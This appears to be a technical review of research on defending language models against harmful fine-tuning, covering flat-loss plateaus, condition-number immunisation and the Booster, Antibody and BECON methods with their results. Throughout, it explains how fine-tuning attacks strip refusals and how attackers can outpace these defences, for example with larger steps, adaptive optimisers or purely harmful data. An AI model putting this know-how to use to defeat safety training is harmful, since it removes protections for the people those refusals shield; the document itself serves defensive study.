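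The general proof has a gap because it allows an error proportional to the cube of the total distance moved. This distance grows in proportion to t, so the error can grow as t³, while the predicted damage grows as t⁴. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴, so the error could cancel the predicted damage early in training, the period the result is meant to describe. The example avoids this only because its refusal loss is exactly quadratic. The theory also assumes that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps and, in its simplest form, that the original model's safe answers are ideal.

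Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on seven data sets and had another model rate the fine-tuned models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows some of the average ratings.

| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all parameters | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all parameters |
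|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 bad medical answers | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 explicitly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Benign data can do serious damage, since 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness rating from 1.24 to 3.63. But with LoRA, neither the mathematics problems nor the dialogue summaries made Llama more harmful, which contradicts Springer and colleagues' claim that the damage is unavoidable.

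Springer and colleagues also calculated how far each finished update extended into the high-curvature directions. When they trained all the parameters, this overlap was generally larger for the data sets that did more damage, with one exception among the seven. With LoRA, the overlap had no clear relationship to the damage. Even a perfect relationship would not confirm the proposed mechanism, because the overlap could have been present from the first step. They did not measure the third condition, the bending of the path, because the calculation required too much compute.

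The evidence for the first condition is stronger but still limited. The eigenvalues of the estimated Fisher matrix fell off steeply, as predicted. However, the estimate came from 100 safe answers, with the gradients compressed to 4,096 numbers. If each answer contributed one gradient, at most 100 eigenvalues could be nonzero for any model.

Some of the damage attributed to benign data may come from the training settings. Springer and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻⁴ for Qwen and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama, which may partly explain why the two models' results differed. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, raising the step size from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ increased the distance the weights moved from 0.25 to 3.14. Smaller steps may therefore reduce the risk from benign data, but they help much less against harmful data, which can undo refusals over a far shorter distance.

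## How a flat harmful loss slows harmful training

A wide safety basin gives little protection against harmful fine-tuning, because gradient descent quickly finds a direction that leads out of it. A plateau of the harmful loss, where that loss is high and its gradient small, should instead slow the training itself. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each update changes the parameters in proportion to the gradient.
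2. In the released model, the harmful gradient is small.
3. Harmful data therefore moves the released model only a little.

This argument holds for the first few steps of plain gradient descent, but fine-tuning can take thousands. Over a longer run, the outcome also depends on the optimiser, the other training data, and how far the plateau extends.

### A single update on mixed data

In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues apply the argument to a fine-tuning service, where harmful examples arrive mixed with benign ones. SGD averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch. Suppose 2 examples out of 10 are harmful, their gradients point in the same direction, and every gradient has length 1. The harmful examples then contribute 0.2 to the average gradient. On a plateau where their gradients have length 0.1, they contribute only 0.02. Nguyen and colleagues treat contributions this small as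 negligible at the start of fine-tuning, and the update as coming almost entirely from the benign examples.

Benign examples can change the harmful loss too. By the earlier estimate r‖g‖, if the harmful gradient has length 0.1 and the step has length 0.05, the harmful loss falls by at most about 0.005, whatever data produced the step. A plateau should therefore also protect against benign training, as long as the model stays close to where it started. *Antibody* gives a more detailed formula for the effect of a benign update on any test example. But the formula assumes that the harmful examples no longer contribute to the update, so it can't show that their influence stays small.

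The evidence for the second premise is also limited to the start of fine-tuning, when Nguyen and colleagues measured smaller harmful gradients in their defended model.

A harmful gradient of exactly zero would be even better than a small one, because plain gradient descent would never leave a local minimum where the harmful loss is still high. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reject this option in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, arguing that such minima are rare in deep networks, that finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation, and that training with added noise can escape from it. A plateau is a more modest goal, since the gradient only has to be small.

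### How much a smaller gradient helps

Suppose an attacker needs to lower the harmful loss by 2, which makes a compliant answer about seven times as likely. On a constant slope g, a gradient descent step with learning rate s moves the parameter by s·g and lowers the loss by s·g². With s = 0.1 and g = 1, the loss falls by 0.1 per step, so the attacker needs 20 steps. With the same s and g = 0.1, it falls by 0.001 per step, so the attacker needs 2,000.

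The number of steps grows with the square because, on a slope a tenth as steep, the parameter has to travel ten times as far to lower the loss by 2 (a distance of 20 instead of 2), and each step is a tenth as long.

An attacker who can make the step size 100 times larger needs only 20 steps again. A constant slope has no curvature, so large steps don't become unstable. Rosati and colleagues therefore think that simply reducing the curvature of the harmful loss is unlikely to stop an attacker, although their analysis of earlier defences suggests that a more selective reduction might give some resistance. The problem is smaller in a fine-tuning service, where the provider chooses the step size.

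### How far the plateau extends

The calculation changes if the slope gets steeper along the way. Suppose the harmful loss is −½x², where x is the distance from the top of a hill. The slope at x has magnitude x, and the curvature is −1. Each step of gradient descent with step size s = 0.1 makes x, and therefore the gradient, 10% larger, so the gradient grows tenfold in about 24 steps (1.1²⁴ ≈ 10).

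Starting with a gradient one tenth as large therefore adds only about 24 steps. To lower the loss by 2, gradient descent needs 9 steps from a starting gradient of 1, 32 from 0.1 and 56 from 0.01. On the constant slope, it would need 20, 2,000 and 200,000 steps.

Slopes like this arise easily in neural networks because the layers multiply one weight by another. In the earlier one-parameter model, the probability of compliance was 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Now let z = −5 + ab, where a and b are two weights that both start at 0.1. Initially, the harmful loss is about 5 and the harmful gradient has a length of only 0.14. But the slope along each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the gradient grows as the weights do. With s = 0.1, both weights grow by almost 10% per step at first, and after 34 steps the model is more likely than not to comply. Starting both weights at 0.01 makes the initial gradient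 ten times smaller but delays this by only about 24 steps.

The first section described a better kind of plateau, where the slope stays small until the model complies. Both models have a high harmful loss and a small gradient at release, so measuring them only at release can't distinguish them.

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen and colleagues create their plateau by penalising the fall in the harmful loss after one simulated step of length 0.1. The penalty doesn't measure the loss further away. If the slope is 0.1 up to a distance of 0.1 and 1 after that, gradient descent with s = 0.1 takes 10 steps to cross the plateau and another 20 to finish lowering the loss by 2, for a total of 30 steps, compared with 20 without the plateau. The real plateau may extend well beyond the distance used in training, since nothing forces the slope to change there.

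Benign data can also move a model off the plateau. Suppose the harmful loss near the released model is 5 − uv, and the released model is at u = v = 0. The harmful gradient is zero there, so harmful data alone would not move the model. Suppose the data set also includes a benign task with the loss ½(v − 1)². With step size s = 0.1, seven steps on the benign task raise v to 0.52. The harmful loss then falls with a slope of 0.52 as u increases, so the harmful examples in the data set can now move the model.

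This is close to the mechanism Springer and colleagues propose for the damage from benign training. They consider a benign loss whose curvature bends the training path towards directions that matter for refusals, whereas in this example the curvature is in the harmful loss. In both cases, the gradients at release do not indicate the later harm.

### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

The first premise, that updates are proportional to the gradient, holds for plain gradient descent but not for AdamW, the optimiser that Nguyen and colleagues use in their simulated attacks. AdamW divides gradients by their recent typical size, so if a plateau makes all the harmful gradients ten times smaller, its steps stay about as long as before.

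In an idealised version, every step has a length of 0.1 regardless of the gradient. On a constant slope of 0.1, the loss falls by 0.01 per step, and the attacker needs 200 steps instead of 2,000. The plateau still slows the attacker because the parameter has to travel further, but the slowdown is now proportional to the reduction in the gradient rather than to the square of that reduction.

The table gives the number of steps needed to lower the harmful loss by 2, for plain gradient descent with s = 0.1 and for steps with a fixed length of 0.1.

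| Shape of the harmful loss | Plain, initial slope 1 | Plain, initial slope 0.1 | Fixed length, initial slope 1 | Fixed length, initial slope 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant slope | 20 | 2,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Slope that steepens with distance (curvature −1) | 9 | 32 | 13 | 20 |
| Slope of 0.1 for a distance of 0.1, then 1 | – | 30 | – | 21 |

A narrow plateau hardly slows an optimiser like AdamW. If AdamW moves each of ten million trainable parameters by its step size of 10⁻⁵, the overall step is about 0.03 long, so four steps in the same direction would cover more than 0.1.

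The rescaling matters less when the data is mostly benign. Benign gradients then determine the typical gradient size for most parameters, except those that the benign examples barely affect, so dividing by that size doesn't enlarge the small harmful gradients relative to the benign ones. The argument for a plateau is therefore stronger for a fine-tuning service, with its mixed data and fixed settings, than for public weights that an attacker can train on purely harmful data.

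### Uneven curvature and the condition number

Some researchers have tried to slow harmful training by making the curvature of the harmful loss very uneven. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) call a model immunised if its harmful loss has a much larger condition number κ (the largest curvature divided by the smallest) than it would have without the defence. They also require that the condition number for the model's original task doesn't increase, and that its performance on that task stays about the same.

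The theory covers linear probing, in which the attacker freezes the network that computes the features and trains only a linear layer on top. With a squared-error loss, the Hessian for this layer is θᵀKθ, where θ is the matrix that turns inputs into features and K = XᵀX summarises the harmful inputs X. The developer can therefore change the curvature by choosing θ. Suppose there are two features, each with a curvature of 1. If the developer multiplies the second feature by 0.1, its curvature falls to 0.01, and the condition number κ rises from 1 to 100. The attacker's layer can still use the feature, but its weight has to grow to 10 instead of 1.

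A choice of θ can maximise the condition number for the harmful task while minimising it for the original one only if the two tasks depend on the data in different ways. No such choice exists if the inputs for both tasks vary most along the same directions, in the same order.

Zheng and colleagues tested their method on house sales data, with sale price prediction as the "harmful" task and lot size prediction as the original one. The method made the condition number about 19 times larger for sale price and 19 times smaller for lot size. They also applied it to two image classifiers, with recognising car models as the harmful task. The condition number for cars rose by a factor of 2.4 in a ResNet18 network and 7.9 in a vision transformer. Linear probing learned to recognise cars more slowly after their method than after the others they tried. The ResNet18's accuracy on its original task fell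 from 68.24% to 62.36%, but the transformer's rose from 81.78% to 82.79%.

The theoretical case for a large condition number comes from a standard result about gradient descent. If w₀ is the starting point, w* the minimum and wₜ the point after t steps of a suitable size, then

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖².

The right-hand side halves every 69 steps when κ = 100 and about every 6,900 steps when κ = 10,000. It is an upper bound, so training is at least this fast and could be much faster.

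For example, let L(u, v) = ½u² + ½·10⁻⁶v², so that κ is one million. Starting from (1, 0), gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches the minimum in a single step, because the attacker doesn't have to move along the gentle direction, v. The bound guarantees only that the squared distance to the minimum falls from 1 to at most 0.999999 after that step.

Even when gradient descent moves along the gentle direction, its slowness may not matter. From (0, 1), it takes about 693,000 steps to cover half the distance to the minimum, but the loss starts at only 0.0000005. For the loss to be 2 along this direction, the starting point has to be 2,000 away from the minimum, where the gradient is 0.002. So the slowdown from the condition number matters only if the model starts on a plateau, where the harmful loss is high and the gradient is small.

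Zheng and colleagues measured convergence with exact line search, which picks the step size that lowers the loss most at each step. This makes the comparison fairer, since a badly chosen step size can make any task look slow. The speed of convergence still depends on the starting point, however. In the earlier valley L(u, v) = 50u² + ½v², where κ is 100, exact line search reaches the minimum from (1, 0) in one step, but from (1, 100) it lowers the loss by only about 4% per step.

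A different optimiser can also reduce the effect of uneven curvature. Suppose the curvature is 100 along u and 0.0001 along v, and training starts at u = v = 1. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 takes about 693,000 steps to halve v. An optimiser that moves each parameter by 0.01 per step takes 50 steps. AdamW behaves roughly like this when the steep and gentle directions each correspond to a single parameter, but its advantage is much smaller when every direction mixes many parameters.

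In Rosati and colleagues' theoretical guarantees, if the largest curvature rises by a factor of 100, the number of steps that guarantees a given result rises by a factor of 10,000 for plain gradient descent. For Nesterov's method, which uses momentum from earlier steps, the factor is only 10. The two guarantees use different measures of success and describe the worst case, so neither gives the slowdown a particular attacker would face.

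Rosati and colleagues nevertheless consider raising the largest curvature the most promising way to slow harmful training, because it limits the step size. Like the rescaling objection to flatness, their method, SpecDef, relies on being able to change a model's weights without changing its outputs. It enlarges the largest singular values of some weight matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs most) and inserts extra layers that cancel the change. This makes the loss much more sharply curved, so the optimiser must take smaller steps, ideally so small that the updates have no numerical effect. The researchers argue that this also slows optimisers that estimate the curvature, although they prove a limit on all such defences, which a later section covers.

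### A bound with both curvature and gradients

Nguyen and colleagues also criticise the use of an upper bound to show that training is slow. They call a large condition number necessary but not sufficient for slow training. It is necessary only if the attacker chooses a good step size. For example, the loss ½·0.001w² has a condition number of 1, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 takes about 6,900 steps to halve w.

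Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the loss that remains. Let Dₜ be the harmful loss after t steps minus its lowest possible value, and let gₜ be the length of the harmful gradient at that point. If all curvatures lie between σmin and σmax, κ is greater than 2, and the step size s is between 1/(κσmax) and 2/σmax, then

Dₜ₊₁ ≥ qᵗ⁺¹D₀ − c · Σᵢ qᵗ⁻ⁱgᵢ²,

where q = (1 − 1/κ)³ and c = (s − 1/(κσmax))(1 − 1/κ²). The sum runs over the steps taken so far. A large condition number keeps q close to 1, so the first term shrinks slowly. Small gradients keep the second term small.

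The proof has three steps:

1. A loss that curves upwards lies above its tangent, so one step of gradient descent can lower it by at most s·g².
2. Part of this maximum fall is at most a fixed share of the remaining gap D, because the squared gradient can't exceed 2σmax·D. The rest stays in the formula as a gradient term.
3. Applying the result to each step in turn gives the sum.

The theorem as printed starts the sum at i = 1, which wrongly leaves out the gradient of the released model. After one step the sum would be empty, and the formula would rule out the one-step success in the quadratic example. Applying the one-step inequality from the proof repeatedly gives a sum that starts at i = 0. The correction matters because the released model's gradient is the one a plateau reduces most directly.

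For example, let D₀ = 2, s = 0.1, σmax = 10 and κ = 10,000, and suppose that the gradient has a length of 0.1 throughout. After 100 steps, the bound guarantees a gap of at least 1.84. If the gradient has a length of 1 instead, the bound is about −7.9, which is uninformative because the gap can't be negative. In the first case, lowering σmin to make the condition number 100 times larger raises the guarantee only from 1.84 to 1.90.

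As κ grows, the bound approaches D₀ − s·Σgᵢ². This matches the calculation for the constant slope, in which each step lowers the loss by s·g². The same bound follows directly from the first step of the proof and holds for any convex loss (one that never curves downwards), whatever its condition number. In the example it gives 1.90, which is better than the theorem's 1.84, so the theorem's guarantee comes mostly from the small gradients.

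High curvature can still help, because it limits the attacker's step size. On a constant slope, an attacker could compensate for a tenfold smaller gradient by making the step size 100 times larger. With σmax = 10, plain gradient descent becomes unstable at any step size above 0.2, so an attacker who starts at 0.1 can at most double it. This seems a better reason than the bound for combining the two approaches.

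The theorem assumes that the harmful loss curves upwards in every direction, everywhere. With a stable step size, the gradient would then never grow from one step to the next, so a small gradient at release would guarantee small gradients for the whole run. But the assumption rules out the case that most weakens a plateau's protection, in which the slope steepens as the model moves away. In a real network, the theorem's sum has to stay small along the whole path of the attack, but the defence only trains for small gradients near the start.

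Nguyen and colleagues also assume that every gradient uses the full data set, and they leave SGD to future work. This restriction is minor for a convex loss, because batch gradients equal the full gradient on average, so the average fall per step is still at most s·g². Where the loss curves downward, though, noise can push a model off a narrow plateau.

Nguyen and colleagues describe their method as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. Their attacks use AdamW, so the experiments don't test the theorem directly, but the results are consistent with its general prediction that longer training and larger steps weaken the defence.

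### Whether a small gradient means the harm is already learned

Gradients also become small when training is nearly finished, so a model with a small harmful gradient may have already learned to comply with harmful requests. In the one-parameter model, for example, the harmful loss is very flat at z = 5, where the model answers 99.3% of these requests.

The obvious reply is that on a plateau the harmful loss is still high. This is possible only if the curvature is low enough. Suppose that the curvature is at least σmin everywhere. As the model moves towards the harmful minimum, the slope must shrink by at least σmin for each unit of distance. If it starts at g, it reaches zero within a distance of g/σmin. On a graph of slope against distance, the total fall in the loss is at most the area of a triangle with height g and base g/σmin, so

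D ≤ g²/(2σmin), or equivalently ½g² ≥ σmin·D.

If the harmful gradient is 0.1 and the harmful loss is 2 above its minimum, σmin can be at most 0.0025. If σmin were 0.1, the same gradient would put the harmful loss within 0.05 of its minimum, and the worry would be justified.

Nguyen and colleagues use this inequality to answer the objection. Their training lowers the smallest curvature, so the loss can be high while the gradient is small. They checked the effect by tracking the curvature of a single LoRA module during the training of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The smallest curvature fell and the largest rose, as they intended. This is only a small part of a small model, but estimating the condition number of a larger one would take too much computation.

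Before fine-tuning, the defended Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 0.67% of malicious prompts, compared with 0.81% for the model with ordinary safety training. So the defended model had not learned to comply openly with harmful requests.

However, a low harmful score doesn't guarantee a high harmful loss. A model that always chooses its likelier response can refuse everything even when one more step of training would make it comply. Reporting the harmful loss itself would address this more directly. The results after fine-tuning on school mathematics with 20% harmful data are more reassuring. The defended model's harmful score rose only to 3.72%, compared with 23.94% after ordinary safety training, and a model that close to complying would probably have scored higher.

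The inequality doesn't show that a plateau is wide, because curvature in a real network can be negative, and negative curvature satisfies σmin ≤ 0.0025 just as very small positive curvature does. If the loss is convex, a gradient of 0.1 and a gap of 2 put the harmful minimum at least 20 units away, and plain gradient descent with s = 0.1 needs at least 2,000 steps to reach it. But if the loss curves downwards, a model with the same gradient and gap can lose its protection in 32 steps.

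A plateau can be long only if harmful solutions are far away, and in ordinary models they are close. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiments from the previous section, safety collapsed after harmful training moved the parameters by only 0.071. Rosati and colleagues doubt that developers can increase this distance much. A pretrained model is already close to good solutions for many tasks, and earlier methods that tried to push it further from the harmful ones were ineffective.

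## Training language models to be flat on harmful data

A developer can flatten the harmful loss during safety training by adding a penalty to the alignment loss. The training data pairs each harmful request with a refusal, which is the target for the alignment loss, and a compliant answer, which is the target for the harmful loss. The compliant answers let the developer estimate how quickly the harmful loss would fall under attack.

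Booster, Antibody and BECON all work this way. Huang and colleagues proposed Booster. Quoc Nguyen is first author of both the Antibody paper and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, which proposes BECON. Antibody also changes how the provider trains on the user's data, so the full method works only in a fine-tuning service.

### One simulated harmful step

Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training breaks down because harmful examples push the weights in a harmful direction. Booster simulates one such push at every training step and penalises the resulting fall in the harmful loss. It minimises

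L_align(θ) + λ · [L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − r·g/‖g‖)],

where g is the harmful gradient, r the length of the simulated step and λ a fixed weight. The bracket is an estimate of the one-sided sharpness, the largest fall in the harmful loss within a distance r. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the alignment loss on a batch of refusals.
2. Compute the harmful gradient g on a batch of compliant answers.
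3. Move a distance r against g and compute the harmful gradient there, g′.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them with the alignment gradient plus λ(g − g′).

The difference g − g′ comes from the curvature between the two points. For small r, it is approximately r·Hg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian of the harmful loss. This is also the gradient of r‖g‖, so the update reduces the norm of the harmful gradient without requiring the Hessian.

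In the earlier model with two weights, z = −5 + ab and the probability of compliance is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At a = b = 1, the harmful loss is 4.02 and its gradient g is (−0.982, −0.982). A simulated step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.14 and changes the gradient to g′ = (−1.048, −1.048). The difference g − g′ is (0.066, 0.066), and subtracting it moves both weights towards zero. At a = b = 0, the harmful loss is 5.007 and its gradient is zero, but this is the narrow kind of plateau described in the previous section.

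The penalty would be dangerous by itself because its first term, L_harm(θ), trains the model to comply. The alignment loss prevents this by keeping refusals likely and the harmful loss high.

### An adaptive penalty weight

With a fixed λ, the alignment loss can undo the progress on sharpness at some steps. In the *Antibody* paper, Nguyen and colleagues derive a weight that changes from step to step. Let A be the gradient of the alignment loss and S the gradient of the sharpness. They look for the update direction δ that is closest to A but still satisfies S·δ ≥ a, where a is the minimum progress on sharpness. Only movement along S affects this condition, so the smallest sufficient correction to A is a multiple of S:

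δ = A + λS, with λ = max(0, (a − S·A)/‖S‖²).

In their experiments a is 5‖S‖², which gives λ = max(0, 5 − S·A/‖S‖²).

Suppose A = (1, 0) and S = (−0.1, 0.1), so that lowering the alignment loss makes the harmful loss sharper. A fixed weight of 5 gives the direction (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to S and so leaves the sharpness unchanged. The formula gives a weight of 10 and the direction (0, 1), which reduces the sharpness. If A were (−1, 0), the alignment step would already reduce the sharpness enough, so λ would be zero.

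Nguyen and colleagues also tried the adaptive weight in Booster. On AG News, where the task is to sort news articles into four categories, the weight cut the harmful score from 15.88% to 8.97%. In the full Antibody method, it reduced the harmful score on GSM8K, the school mathematics task, from 2.15% to 1.24%, while accuracy fell from 15.60% to 15.07%.

### Down-weighting examples the model would refuse

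Antibody's second part operates while the provider trains on the user's data. For each example, it compares the probability of the user's answer with that of a generic refusal to the same request:

score = log p(user's answer) − log p(refusal).

A softmax then turns the scores in a batch into weights that add up to one. If a batch has two benign examples with scores of 3 and 1 and a harmful one with a score of −4, the weights are 0.880, 0.119 and 0.0008. With equal weights, the harmful example would have contributed a third of the update.

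In this example, the benign answer to which the model already assigns a higher probability also gets seven times the weight of the other. This weighting could slow learning on difficult examples, and adding it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 16.00% to 13.83%. Users might also have more trouble training the model on legitimate data that it tends to refuse, such as questions about dangerous drug doses. The paper includes no user task that tests this.

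The weighting works only as long as the model tends to refuse. If harmful training weakens that tendency, the harmful examples gain weight and the damage speeds up. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a third term to the safety training. This term applies the same simulated harmful step as the sharpness penalty, then trains the model to give generic refusals even at the shifted parameters. Its weight is small, at 0.05, because higher weights gave slightly worse harmful scores and lower accuracy.

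### Sample weights and curvature in BECON

BECON uses Booster's penalty with two changes. First, Nguyen and colleagues give more weight to the harmful examples whose losses change most in the simulated step, so the penalty depends most on the examples an attacker could exploit fastest. If the loss changes by 1 for one example and not at all for another, their settings give the first a weight of 0.88 and the second 0.12.

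The other change aims for a large condition number. BECON estimates curvature by multiplying gradients by themselves and adding up the results, much like the Fisher matrix of Springer and colleagues. The procedure is cheap enough for a large model:

1. Split a batch of 16 harmful examples into four groups of four.
2. Compute the average gradient of each group and its squared length.
3. Change the parameters to make the longest of the four gradients longer and the shortest one shorter.

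If two groups have the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), the estimated curvatures are 9 and 1, up to a constant factor, and the condition number is 9. Increasing the first gradient's length to 4 and reducing the second's to 0.5 raises the condition number to 64. When the gradients aren't perpendicular, the largest squared length is only a lower bound on the largest estimated curvature, and the smallest squared length is only an upper bound on the smallest curvature.

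An estimate from four gradients can capture the curvature in at most four directions, while a LoRA adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model has millions of directions. Strictly, the estimate also requires answers sampled from the model itself, but BECON uses the harmful answers in the data. Nguyen and colleagues tested both kinds of answers and found that the harmful scores differed by at most 1.7 points.

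BECON uses the harmful answers, so the average of the four group gradients is the harmful gradient of the batch. The plateau penalty is meant to shorten this average, and lengthening the longest group gradient works against that.

### Results in a fine-tuning service

Nguyen and colleagues tested each method on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 200 were harmful. They fine-tuned for 20 epochs with AdamW and a step size of 10⁻⁵, and averaged the scores over three random seeds. They used separate sets of harmful requests for safety training (4,972 requests), the attack and the test (699 prompts). This improves on earlier work, including Booster, where the three sets overlapped and a defence that had only flattened the loss on examples it had already seen could look better than it was.

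The table includes two older defences, Vaccine and Lisa. Vaccine trains the model to withstand shifts in its internal activity. Lisa alternates between the user's data and refusals during fine-tuning and limits how far the weights move. AlpacaEval is a set of general instructions. All numbers are percentages, and lower harmful scores are better.

| Method | Harmful score, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Harmful score, SST2 | Harmful score, AG News | Harmful score, AlpacaEval |
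|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.94 | 10.90 | 36.29 | 34.57 | 39.48 |
| Vaccine | 23.60 | 11.70 | 44.16 | 39.73 | 55.94 |
| Lisa | 5.86 | 9.23 | 22.94 | 20.93 | 11.44 |
| Booster | 9.06 | 16.27 | 14.31 | 15.88 | 36.91 |
| BECON | 3.72 | 15.43 | 11.16 | 13.59 | – |
| Antibody | 1.24 | 15.07 | 1.48 | 1.24 | 24.18 |

On GSM8K, the undefended model gave harmful answers to about 167 of the 699 test prompts. The number was about 63 with Booster, 26 with BECON and 9 with Antibody.

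Booster, BECON and Antibody also learned the mathematics task better than the undefended model. Booster did so even with entirely clean data, reaching an accuracy of 16.53% compared with 12.23% for the undefended model, so ignoring the harmful fifth of the data can't be the only reason for its advantage. Ordinary safety training may have made the model worse at learning mathematics, and the flatness penalty may have reduced this side effect. Neither paper investigates the cause.

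Antibody did worst on AlpacaEval, where its harmful score was 24.18%, more than twice Lisa's. Booster barely improved on no defence there. Unlike the other tests, this one used 700 examples, 100 epochs (about 4,400 steps instead of 1,250) and only one random seed. The longer training probably isn't the main cause of Antibody's poor result, because its harmful score on GSM8K stayed below 10% even after 100 epochs, about 6,250 steps.

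The type of data is a more likely explanation. Benign instructions and harmful requests both ask for open-ended help, so training on benign instructions may change the model's answers to harmful requests more than training on arithmetic does. *Antibody*'s formula for the effect of a benign update includes a term for the similarity between the benign and harmful examples, and the argument for safety depends on this term being small. Users of a real service may well upload data that is more like AlpacaEval than like film reviews.

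The results also depend on the model. On GSM8K, Booster lowered the harmful score of Qwen-2-7B from 14.54% to 2.19%, slightly better than BECON's 2.48%. For Gemma-2-9B, Booster lowered it only from 32.05% to 22.13%, compared with 8.15% for BECON and 0.91% for Antibody. But when Gemma was trained on the film reviews, the score was 11.30% with Antibody and 4.10% with a combination of Booster and Lisa.

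All three methods take much longer than ordinary safety training, which took one hour on Llama-2-7B. Booster took 5.1 hours, BECON 5.7 and Antibody 5.8. The developer does this training only once, but Antibody also lengthens every user's fine-tuning run, from 0.26 to 0.46 hours in this test.

### How much comes from flatness

The weighting of the user's examples and the refusal term contribute to Antibody's 1.24%, along with the plateau. Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts of both methods separately on GSM8K.

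| Training | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| Antibody, flatness penalty only | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| Antibody, flatness penalty and weighting | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| Antibody, complete | 1.24 | 15.07 |
| BECON, plateau penalty only | 10.40 | 15.07 |
| BECON, curvature terms only | 20.13 | 15.00 |
| BECON, complete | 3.72 | 15.43 |

The flatness penalty alone cut the harmful score by 46% in Antibody and 57% in BECON. Booster, which uses only a flatness penalty, cut it by 62%. So flatness prevents about half of the harmful answers in this test, and the best results also need other techniques.

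Another table in the BECON paper lists the plateau penalty alone with a harmful score of 8.92% instead of 10.40%, and an accuracy of 15.30% instead of 15.07%. The paper describes both results as the same variant in the same setting and doesn't explain the difference, which could be due to chance. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated a different variant of BECON on Qwen-2-7B, the harmful score on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 1.47 points across seeds, about the size of this gap. If the spread is similar here, the plateau penalty is no better or worse than Booster's 9.06%, and the extra weight on sensitive examples has no clear benefit. On AG News, the two were practically tied, at 15.93% and 15.88%.

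Antibody's 13.02% is harder to explain. The paper describes Booster as Antibody's flatness penalty with a constant weight, and reports that the adaptive weight consistently made Booster safer. The flatness penalty with the adaptive weight should therefore score below Booster's 9.06%, but it scored about four points higher, perhaps because some setting differed between the two experiments. The BECON paper gives another figure, 10.87%, for "Antibody (alignment stage only)", which probably includes the refusal term as well as flatness. Given these discrepancies, it is best to say that flatness reduces harmful answers on this task from 24% to between about 9% and 13%.

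The weighting closes most of the remaining gap in Antibody, lowering the score from 13.02% to 4.44%. Other interventions during fine-tuning may work about as well. Booster followed by Lisa scored 1.29% on GSM8K, almost the same as Antibody, although its accuracy was lower, at 12.23%.

In BECON, the curvature terms account for the rest. On GSM8K, they had little effect alone but a large effect when combined with the plateau penalty, as the theory in the previous section suggests. The other tasks don't show this pattern. On AG News, the curvature terms alone scored 13.59%, the same as the complete method. On SST2, the curvature terms alone scored 12.49%, the plateau penalty alone 13.07%, and the combination 11.16%. For the newer Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the curvature terms alone did better than the complete method, at 3.05% compared with 4.77%.

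This overlap may occur because both parts shorten some harmful gradients. The curvature terms do so by shrinking the shortest of the four group gradients. Nguyen and colleagues consider this alternative explanation and answer it with their curvature measurements. Measuring the harmful gradients of a model trained only with the curvature terms would test it more directly.

An earlier condition-number method performed poorly, which is another reason for caution. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted Zheng and colleagues' method to Llama-2-7B, the model's harmful score on GSM8K was 27.75%, worse than with no defence. The adaptation may have been a poor fit, because the original theory covers only a linear layer on top of a frozen network.

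### Measured gradients and curvature

The harmful score is only indirect evidence of a plateau. In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues got more direct evidence by measuring gradients at the start of fine-tuning. After ordinary safety training, the gradients on harmful data were large compared with those on benign data, but after flatness training they were smaller.

This is the best evidence that the penalty works as intended. However, the paper plots the distributions of the lengths but gives no averages, so we can't say whether the harmful gradients became two or twenty times smaller. By the earlier calculations, plain gradient descent on a constant slope would take 4 times as many steps in the first case and 400 times as many in the second.

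BECON's curvature measurements cover only one module of a small model. Nguyen and colleagues also computed the VISAGE score, which was 31.81 for BECON and 18.75 for Booster. This suggests that BECON has a somewhat deeper safety basin than Booster, but the score is based on random changes to the weights, so it can't confirm a plateau.

An attacker won't use the developer's data, so the flatness needs to extend to new harmful examples. The evidence that it does is mostly encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues attacked BECON with PureBad, a separate collection of 100 harmful examples, which made up 10% of the user's data. The harmful score on GSM8K was 2.48%, compared with 11.30% for the undefended model.

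But the developer needs many harmful examples. Booster's harmful score on GSM8K rose from 9.06% when safety training used 4,972 harmful requests to 31.19% with 2,500 and 43.49% with 1,000. Antibody was much less sensitive, scoring 8.44% with 1,000 requests. A penalty on a small sample seems to flatten the loss around those examples and leave it steep for others, and Antibody's other parts seem to make up for most of this.

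### Why mixed data helps, and for how long

In a fine-tuning service, larger benign gradients can outweigh a small harmful one. An attacker with public weights can train on harmful data alone, which removes the benign gradients, and BECON's protection weakens considerably against such attacks.

Booster's score depends heavily on the share of harmful data. On GSM8K, it was 1.76% when 5% of the data was harmful, 2.91% at 10%, 9.06% at 20% and 13.49% at 25%. BECON's score rose from 2.00% to 7.06% over the same range, while Antibody's stayed between 0.95% and 1.29%.

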